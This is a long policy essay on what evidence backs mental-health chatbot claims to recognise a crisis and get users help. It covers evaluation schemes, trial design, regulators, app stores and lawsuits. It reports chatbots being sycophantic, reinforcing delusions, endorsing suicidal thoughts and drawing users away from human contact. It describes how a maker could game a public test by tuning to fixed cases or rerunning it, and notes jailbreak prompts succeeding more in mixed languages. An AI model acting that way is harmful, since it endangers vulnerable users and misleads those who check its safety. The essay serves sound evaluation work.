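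Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested whether VERA-MH gives reliable grades. They simulated 90 conversations between invented users and three general-purpose models, and three clinicians graded each one. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between an AI judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The judge marked half of the conversations as potentially harmful because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or safe, so chatbots should be tested on whether they ask about suicide risk as well as whether they notice signs of it.

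Two details in the study limit what a company can claim from such a test. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best grade and the worst. The AI judge caught only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' grades of serious potential harm, depending on the model used. If a company's judge catches 80%, a test that finds no harm in 300 conversations would rule out a harm rate above about 1.25%, instead of 1%.

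Companies more often offer satisfaction scores or ratings of empathy. Keeman and Keeman found that empathy scores were statistically the same across the three models, while scores for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10 between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. Anyone measuring only empathy would have missed the change. Satisfaction scores can be even more misleading. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About three-quarters often found it helpful, but more than half reported that a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the rest but more harm, so a high average satisfaction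 score could conceal harm to the people a crisis claim is about.

### Connecting the user to help

A claim that an app "gets you help" needs evidence of how many users reached a person, and how soon. Counts of referrals or taps on a helpline number are weaker evidence, and they could be far higher. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. According to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 70% score high on the test, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. If users of the imaginary app behaved the same way, fewer than 143 of the 1,425 people it caught would open that page.

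Surveys of chatbot users have found similar results. None of the 53 people whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed about using AI in a crisis reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, but this had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People whose chatbot suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. These answers rely on people's memories of the past year, and those with supportive friends may get that suggestion more often.

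In the study behind *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, the most common reason people gave for not planning to use a helpline was doubt that it would help, and two-thirds of the 74 participants had never called one. Even people who call may not get further care. In a US study summarised in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of the callers in crisis whom a national helpline referred to mental health care went on to use it.

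Van der Burgt and colleagues ran the right kind of study for this claim. They randomly assigned whether people with severe suicidal thoughts saw a short online exercise about what was stopping them from contacting the helpline. An app maker could randomly assign users to one of two versions of its crisis message, then ask them a week later whether they had spoken to anyone. If the company employs people to contact users, which the example app's maker does not, it should also measure their response times at every hour of the day and night.

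### Making the user safer

The last claim needs a randomised trial that enrols people at risk and compares suicidal thoughts or attempts between groups over several months. Attempts are the more convincing measure, but they are rare, so the trial must be large. If 3% of at-risk users would attempt suicide within a year and the app cut this to 2%, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Therabot's trial had 210 people in total and excluded anyone who was actively suicidal. A trial that measured the severity of suicidal thoughts could be much smaller, but it would support a more modest claim.

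Companies are more likely to have a before-and-after comparison. Hull and colleagues followed 299 users of Slingshot AI's model, all with at least moderate depression or anxiety, and their symptoms fell substantially within ten weeks. But the study had no comparison group, and many users would have improved anyway because people tend to look for help when they feel at their worst. The researchers classed 57% of these users as not responding. Gains can also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 18 chatbot trials with 3,477 participants, in which the benefits for depression and anxiety had largely disappeared three months later.

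Good scores on the earlier parts can't yet substitute for this missing evidence. Varadarajan and colleagues write that nobody has shown that any clinical evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot predicts what happens to high-risk users in real life.

### What can undo a good result

Most tests use simulated users, whose realism is uncertain. Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues rated the simulated users "mostly realistic" overall but only "somewhat realistic" in how they communicated. The researchers had told some of them to be guarded about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of how openly each one spoke matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. A test can therefore contain fewer guarded users, who are the difficult ones, than its designers intended. More encouragingly, human raters in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) judged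 only 1% of simulated exchanges clearly artificial.

*VERA-MH* (2026) warns that there is no gold standard for how realistic simulated users are. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with real people with depression and found differences that earlier work had largely overlooked. A maker with real users can reduce the problem by comparing the simulated messages with a sample of real ones that users have agreed to share.

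Safeguards can also weaken over long conversations, which Saltz and Leibowicz list among the known problems of the leading companies' chatbots. An overall average can hide poor results at one stage of a conversation. In Keeman and Keeman's study, GPT-4o scored 8.41 overall for detecting a crisis but averaged only 3.6 in the early part of a conversation in which a minor disclosed self-harm. A maker should report results by stage of the conversation and test conversations as long as the ones its users have, which means including weeks of history for an app that encourages people to come back every night.

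A company that restricts its app to adults still needs to test it with minors, because teenagers can lie about their age and the detector may work less well on their writing. In the adult survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, younger participants reported more harmful chatbot behaviour than older ones, although they didn't use AI for support more often.

Other languages need their own tests. Suhas and colleagues cite research in which prompts designed to get past safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the writer mixed languages in the same message. Those prompts were attempts to trick a chatbot rather than messages from people in despair, but many bilingual people mix languages when they write to friends. The 300 cases have to be repeated for each group the company sells to, so an app for adults and teenagers in English and Spanish needs 1,200.

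A maker's test result applies only to the version tested, because an update can improve a chatbot's performance on one part of a safety claim and worsen it on another. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the newer models were better at detecting a crisis, but their scores for avoiding harmful or inappropriate advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The newer chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped making referrals sooner.

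Old results can also become impossible to check. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully repeat earlier mental health benchmarks because companies had withdrawn some of the models. Three other models, whose weights are public, behaved differently from before.

The maker should therefore retest whenever it changes the model, the instructions it gives the model, the safety filters or the way the app remembers users. Until it has the new results, it has no evidence for its advertisement. It can automate most of the testing, with clinicians grading a sample. It should rerun the old test cases alongside any new ones, since OpenAI warns that its own measurements may stop being comparable as its methods change. It should also keep some cases hidden from the developers so that they don't tune the app to the test.

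### Refer or engage?

Testing whether a chatbot responds well to a crisis requires agreement on what a good response is, and experts don't fully agree. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, criticise chatbots that answer a person in crisis with a refusal or a standard hotline message. They argue that this design mainly protects the company from liability, and that a teenager opening up for the first time might feel dismissed and not try again. They would rather have the chatbot act like a teacher or religious leader with some training in suicide prevention. It would ask directly about the risk, stay in the conversation, help make a safety plan or rehearse a call to a helpline, and guide the person to human help.

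Seven of the paper's authors work or worked at Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and two work for a company that sells suicide prevention training. The paper also calls for legal protection for developers who follow such guidelines. Microsoft would benefit if regulators accepted the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. The best supporting survey, by Ajmani and colleagues, comes from largely the same team. In it, 60% of respondents took some positive step after talking to the AI, such as using a coping technique or contacting a friend or professional. The respondents were volunteers recalling one memorable conversation, and the survey had no comparison group.

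Participants in a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked six possible replies to a statement of suicidal intent. Those with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or passed them to a person. This preference was weaker among people who had had such thoughts and almost vanished among those with several signs of risk. One in five participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried about who would look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease if the participant were hospitalized. Still, the most popular reply overall acknowledged what the user had said and then showed the standard crisis resources.

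Others think the greater danger is a chatbot that engages too well. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans, warns that simulated intimacy can deepen loneliness and delay people from confiding in someone real. The charity wants companies to stop simulating friendship, romance or therapy for anyone, and to keep emotionally responsive companions away from minors. Dr Whiteside, a clinician, calls for strict guardrails in an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025). The interview also suggests that a chatbot should decline to act as a therapist, help the user think of someone to talk to, and be able to connect people directly to crisis services.

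There is also some evidence for this view. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, users whose chatbots acted like therapists, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking were more likely to rely on AI. A survey can't establish whether the reliance or the chatbot behavior came first. About 16% of participants had no support other than AI, and most of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. One side would say that a chatbot abandons these people if it only gives them a referral, and the other that chatbots may have drawn them away from human contact.

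The two sides are closer than they seem. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to tell users that human support is more reliable, and to recommend emergency care even when users resist. They limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents. The two sides disagree mostly about what the chatbot should do in the minutes before a person takes over, or when no person does.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. Half of the consenting users who showed signs of risk would get a brief, kind acknowledgement and a helpline number. The other half would get the same number after a longer conversation about what was stopping them from seeking help and whom they might tell. Researchers would then measure whether people had spoken to anyone within a week, how severe their suicidal thoughts were after one and three months, and whether they had come to depend on the chatbot. If Kaveladze and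 colleagues are right, more people in the second group would speak to someone, with no rise in dependence. If Samaritans' fears are justified, the second group would become more dependent on the chatbot, and fewer of them would speak to someone, or they would do so later.

A trial comparing crisis responses is feasible. Detecting an increase from 10% to 15% in the share of users who contact someone would take about 700 people per group. An app with a million weekly users might see 1,500 at-risk users in a week, though many would decline to take part. Staff would have to step in when anyone was in immediate danger, which would make differences in suicide attempts hard to detect but would have less effect on ordinary contact with friends and doctors. Until someone runs the trial, a maker can truthfully describe how its chatbot responds but can't claim that the response is the best one.

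### Matching words to evidence

The table below is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. It lists the minimum evidence for increasingly ambitious wording.

| Wording | Minimum evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Shows hotline numbers" | Someone has checked every number, for every country where the app is on sale | A link to a directory that nobody has checked |
| "Shows a hotline number if you say you are suicidal" | 300 independent conversations with open statements and no miss, for each language and age group | A perfect score on 100 invented cases |
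| "Recognises a crisis" | The same, plus 300 conversations with hints or gradual signs, on which the app does as well as clinicians reading the same text; 3,000 harmless conversations; published rates of misses and false alarms | The number of alerts, or overall accuracy |
| "Responds safely in a crisis" | 300 conversations as long as real ones, some with users who refuse help; grading by clinicians, or by an AI judge that the maker has checked against clinicians | User satisfaction or empathy ratings |
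| "Gets you help" | A follow-up of real users showing how many reached a person, and how soon | The number of referrals |
| "Reduces suicide risk" | A randomised trial that enrols people at risk and measures suicidal thoughts or attempts for several months, and a second trial that confirms it | Symptom scores that fall with no comparison group |

Only the row about open statements sets a fixed pass mark, because missing a plain statement of suicidal intent is hard to excuse. Clinicians disagree about hints of suicidal intent, so it is fairer to compare the chatbot with clinicians on the same conversations. For every row, when the maker changes the product, the old evidence no longer counts and the new version needs to be tested.

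A small company could object that, under the table's requirements, a maker that can't afford testing will delete its claim and keep its untested detector. People in crisis may then never learn that the app can help them, and only large companies will be able to advertise crisis support, whether or not their products are better.

The modest claims take little work to support. Checking a list of hotline numbers takes an afternoon, and a small maker can then advertise the numbers as prominently as it likes. The claims in the middle rows cost more to support, but a company that sells subscriptions can afford it. If three clinicians spent 15 minutes each on 300 conversations, that would be 225 hours of work, or $22,500 at $100 an hour, and the VERA-MH software is free. Users also lose little when an untested promise disappears, since even the maker doesn't know whether it is true. But the objection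 is right about the detector itself, because a maker that promises nothing has no reason under this proposal to find out how many crises its app misses. Only a duty to test every detector, advertised or not, would change that.

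## Who could check the claims

If every crisis detector had to be tested, someone would have to run the tests or at least check the maker's results. The possible checkers differ in what they can see, when they check, who pays them and what they can do about a product that fails.

| Who checks | What they can see | When they look | Who pays | If the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything, including real conversations | At any time | The company | The company decides what to do |
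| FDA | Evidence the maker submits, and injury reports | Before sale, then after problems | Taxpayers and fees from makers | Can refuse authorization or act against the product |
| EU notified body | The maker's technical file and quality system | Before sale, then at regular audits | The maker | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| State agencies | Filed policies, protocols and referral counts | Mostly after launch | Taxpayers | Can seek fines |
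| Independent testers | Replies to simulated users | When they have the money | Donors, grants or companies | Can publish the result |
| App stores | The listing and the app | When the maker submits a version | Commission on sales | Can remove the app |
| Courts | Internal records and the user's conversations | After someone is hurt | The parties and taxpayers | Can award damages or order changes |

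### The company itself

Only the company can read its users' real conversations, so only it can estimate how many crises its software misses in practice. It can also test new versions before release. Few small makers publish any results, but OpenAI has published several. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test that OpenAI released in September 2026. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the test, which covers everyday problems because, OpenAI argues, most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies.

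An open test lets outsiders repeat OpenAI's work on invented conversations, but the company still decides what to publish about real ones. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury's complaint that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI has pledged "up to $2 million" for outside research on safety and well-being, which is at most about a fifth of a cent for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users. An opinion article from UC Riverside (2025) calls the pledge "grantwashing", arguing that companies hold back the information and resources such research needs.

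### Public bodies

Among outsiders, only the FDA and the EU's notified bodies can keep a product off the market until its maker shows them evidence. But they assess medical devices, so they don't normally review wellness apps. Notified bodies also depend on fees from the makers they assess, and a maker can choose which one to approach. National authorities supervise notified bodies partly for this reason.

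State agencies cover more chatbots but see only the policies, protocols and referral counts that companies file.

### VERA-MH

VERA-MH, Spring Health's open-source test, is the best documented of the independent schemes, though its independence depends on who runs it. An AI model plays 100 invented users, each of whom has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Another model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, starting with the worst failures, and rates the chatbot on each of the test's five skills. The paper *VERA-MH* estimates that testing one provider costs about $220.

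VERA-MH produces a grid of 20 numbers with no pass mark, so a company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot "was tested with VERA-MH" whatever it scored. Of the 100 simulated users, 90 are at risk, and a chatbot that handled all 90 properly could still fail about one in 30 at-risk users in real use.

The test scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or actions by human staff, so Sonar would get no credit for the call its staff made to an emergency contact within 15 minutes. Each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the test can't measure follow-up. The test is in English, its invented users mostly reflect the US population, and Spring Health says the current version covers only adults. In September 2026, Spring Health (2026) asked for public comments on an extension about harm from other people.

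A company that tests its own chatbot can also cheat. The invented users are public and don't change, so a developer could tune its software to them. Or it could run the test repeatedly and publish the best result. If a chatbot had an even chance of a flattering result on each run, five runs would give it a 97% chance of at least one and cost about $1,100. The researchers acknowledge both problems and note that no independent party verifies reported results.

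Spring Health also has a commercial interest in the test. It sells mental health care, largely through employers, and describes its product Guide as AI that supports people throughout their mental health journey. Its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the test when they choose AI products. Rivals would then have to pass a test that Spring Health wrote. In 2025 the company promised an independent governing body with strict rules on conflicts of interest, and it now credits an outside council as co-developer. But Spring Health employees wrote both of the main papers, and all six clinicians who checked the scoring worked for the company.

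The scores could still be right. Anyone can inspect the code, and the company took comments for 60 days before revising the test. Bentley and colleagues warn against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. An outside group could settle the bias question fairly cheaply by having its own clinicians grade the same conversations.

### MindBench and the app raters

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, and the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a patients' and families' organisation, run MindBench. According to their *MindBench.ai*, it grew out of MINDapps.org, a database that has assessed over 500 mental health apps. Staff answer 105 questions about each app and reassess it every six months. The answers cover matters such as privacy and features, which was enough when apps offered fixed exercises, but they don't show what a chatbot will say to a suicidal user.

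MindBench therefore adds tests of performance. *Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) describes the crisis test, which uses an established questionnaire for people who counsel suicidal clients. The AI reads a client's statement and rates two possible replies. The test compares the AI's ratings with the average from a panel of experts. In one example, a client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. The experts gave 2.14 to a reply that reflected the client's fear back, and −2.14 to one in which the helper pointed to their professional training.

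This measures whether a model can recognize a good reply, not whether it can write one at the right moment. Dwyer and colleagues accept that scoring single exchanges is only a start, and that somebody needs to measure how long-term use affects people. They also invite developers to donate computing credits for the tests, which would make MindBench partly dependent on the companies it rates.

NAMI's *FAQ* (2025) says NAMI will provide information about how different tools perform, including on crisis response, but will not endorse any product. This protects NAMI from vouching for a chatbot that changes the following week. However, a person in distress has to find and read a comparison table, which few will do. A seal of approval would be easier to use, but BetterHelp's privacy seal shows how a company can misuse one.

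### Other independent testers

Transluce, the non-profit that tested 77 model versions, got closer to the real products than most outsiders because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access. It published a template of its agreements with the three companies, the conditions it worked under, and the transcripts, which is a good standard for others to copy. Transluce also plans to release its testing tools by the end of 2026, according to Axios. But a company that dislikes a report can refuse access for the next one. Transluce's funding is not secure either. In a fundraising appeal, it sought $11 million to cover all its work for one year, of which mental health is a small part. Common Sense Media (2026) puts the global market for chatbot-based mental health apps at nearly $2 billion in 2024.

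Sword Health, which develops AI for care, released an open test called MindEval after concluding that existing tests couldn't show whether its own models were safe. Like Spring Health, it has good reasons to want a test that is sound and also one that suits its products.

Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) drew the checklist in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* from 43 studies and suggest that regulators use it for audits. When they tried it on Woebot, they found that the company described testing its detection of worrying language but gave no accuracy figures. They also couldn't find out who carried out the company's yearly privacy assessments. A checklist can expose such gaps without access to the company, but it can't supply the missing figures, and they found qualities such as empathy hard to judge.

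| Scheme | Who is behind it | How it scores crisis handling | Check against clinicians | Products tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA-MH* | Spring Health, which sells care and an AI product | AI judge rates simulated conversations on five skills | Judge and clinicians agree at 0.81, where 1 is perfect | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| MindBench | A hospital and NAMI | Compares the model's ratings of replies with experts' | Experts' ratings are the answer key | General-purpose models, with a separate list for apps |
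| Transluce | A non-profit, with access from developers | AI judges look for 14 behaviours | Over 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours | 77 versions from eight developers |
| MindEval | Sword Health, which develops AI for care | Automated scoring of simulated therapy, not only crises | The company compared its scores with human experts' | 12 models |
| Common Sense Media | A non-profit, with Stanford psychiatrists | Researchers pose as users in crisis | Psychiatrists took part | Purpose-built apps, including Sonar |
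| Checklist | University researchers | Asks whether the chatbot detects self-harm and directs users to help | None reported | Woebot, which has closed |

Most outside testing is of general-purpose models, because outsiders can test those through the interfaces that developers sell. Purpose-built apps, which are more likely to advertise crisis handling, usually have no such interface. Common Sense Media instead had people use the apps, which is slow and yields few conversations.

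### App stores

Apple and Google see an app's listing before the public does, and they can remove the app. Apple's review guidelines already require makers to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements, and Apple can reject an app if it can't validate those claims. Apple could extend this rule by asking for test results before listing an app that claims to recognise a crisis.

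App store reviewers couldn't judge those results well, though. They try an app briefly when its maker submits it, but a chatbot's replies usually come from a model on a server, which the maker can replace without resubmitting the app. The stores also earn commission on subscriptions, and people can use ChatGPT in a web browser without going through a store.

Removing an app can also hurt its users. When Earkick and Youper disappeared during Common Sense Media's assessment, their users got no explanation and no referral to other care. A store that removes a chatbot people confide in should at least require its maker to warn users and direct them to other help.

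### Courts

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that outside testers don't see. In discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, a bereaved family can ask for the company's test results and staff warnings. Most of the families' suits rely on product liability, the law on harm from defective products, so the families don't have to show that the company advertised its chatbot as able to handle a crisis.

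According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI could identify dangerous conversations, stop them, direct users to help and flag messages for human review, yet never stopped their son's conversations. If they are right, ChatGPT failed after detection, at the stage an advertiser would describe as getting the user help.

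At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). According to National Law Review, which counts twelve cases, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. They also say that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with users.

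Coordination lets the families share discovery. National Law Review expects them to seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Little of this appears to have become public so far. A central allegation, reported by AI Productivity, is that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", but no court has ruled on it. Even evidence the parties already hold can stay hidden from the public. OpenAI (2025) says it filed the chat transcripts in the Raine case under seal, and that the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

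The coordination order paused the cases until a trial judge took them over, and more have been filed since. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three new suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate federal suit, a man's estate says ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself. In April a judge let that suit continue alongside a state case brought by the mother's estate, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). No court had found a chatbot company liable by late October.

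The suits against Character.AI have produced even less public evidence. The company agreed in January to settle with the families of several teenagers, and the best-known case, Megan Garcia's, ended without a trial. A settlement sets no precedent and normally leaves the company's documents private. The company's bankruptcy generally pauses any remaining private suits.

Courts are a poor way to check whether a current product works. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a verdict next year would be about a three-year-old model. Discovery may also discourage testing, because a company that measures its failures creates evidence for plaintiffs. Plaintiffs usually answer that failing to test was itself negligent. If juries accept that, lawsuits could push companies to test more, but no jury has yet had the chance to decide.

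### Review before sale

Some critics, including Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, want regulators to review chatbots more closely before they go on sale. The AMA's idea of regulating by function would also bring more products under review. Regulators, however, are considering lighter procedures. In October 2026, American and British officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

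The main difficulty is the regulator's capacity to review chatbots. The FDA took seven and a half months to review even Motivista, whose content barely changes, and a model supplier can release several versions in that time. The cost would be hardest on small makers, although a regulator could ask for a study of detection, which would be far cheaper than a treatment trial. Makers would find it harder to cheat in a review than on a public test, provided the reviewers sent the chatbot their own messages. But if the duty to submit to review depended on what a maker claimed, it would not cover ChatGPT, and other makers could avoid it by deleting a phrase.

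### Independent testing to a public standard

Spring Health supports a shared public test most directly, and Chowdhury makes the general case for outside evaluators. OpenAI's $2 million would pay for about 9,000 runs of VERA-MH at $220 each. People who can investigate odd results would cost more than the runs. fathomai points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the same input can produce different outputs, so testers have to repeat their work and keep up with updates.

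A maker that chooses and pays its own tester gives that tester a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press published a proposal that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, making the first contribution. Pooling would weaken the link between a tester and any one company, but the industry would still decide how much testing to pay for. A levy on companies above a certain size would be safer and could cover the cost of testing for small makers.

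Testers can deal with gaming by keeping some invented users secret, changing them every round and running the test themselves. They need access to do that, and they can't easily examine small apps without an interface like the one two MIT speakers proposed to the FDA's advisers. General-purpose chatbots are easier to include, as Transluce has shown, because testing their replies doesn't depend on what the company advertises. Setting a pass mark is harder because clinicians still disagree about whether a chatbot should refer a suicidal user elsewhere or keep talking. A public standard could begin with responses to open statements of suicidal intent, on which clinicians mostly agree.

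### Registration with incident reports

California, Colorado and Rhode Island require yearly reports on companion chatbots, and patients asked the FDA for stronger reporting on AI devices after sale. A fuller system would require every maker to register its chatbot, name the model it runs on, and report deaths and serious injuries within days. It would take a small maker a few hours a year to comply, and an agency could run the system with a small staff. The system could also require makers to give notice before shutting down an app.

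Incident reports have the same weakness as referral counts. A company can't report a crisis it never noticed, so the product that is worst at detecting crises might report the fewest. The reports are therefore useful for finding products to test, but not for comparing them. To cover general-purpose chatbots, the duty to report would have to depend on the number of users, not on advertising.

Independent testing should be the main check, because no other method here can both measure missed crises and cover products that make no mental health claim. Registration would give testers a list of products. Review before sale makes sense for the few products that alert clinicians, contact emergency services or claim to reduce suicide risk, because a regulator could examine each one properly.

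### The example app

The example app's maker advertises "24/7 emotional support that recognises a crisis and gets you help". Today, an app store would probably accept the listing, and no state would ask for test results. The maker could run VERA-MH on its own chatbot this week, but nobody else would know if it did badly.

A good score on the test would support the claim "recognises a crisis" only for adults writing in English, in conversations with no history, whereas the real app may remember months of earlier conversations. It wouldn't support "gets you help", because the test covers only what the chatbot writes, and only the maker can track what happens to its real users.

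An independent tester with access to the app and some unpublished cases could check the first promise in a few days, for perhaps a few thousand dollars including clinicians' time. For the second, the tester could start by asking whether anyone at the company is on duty at night.
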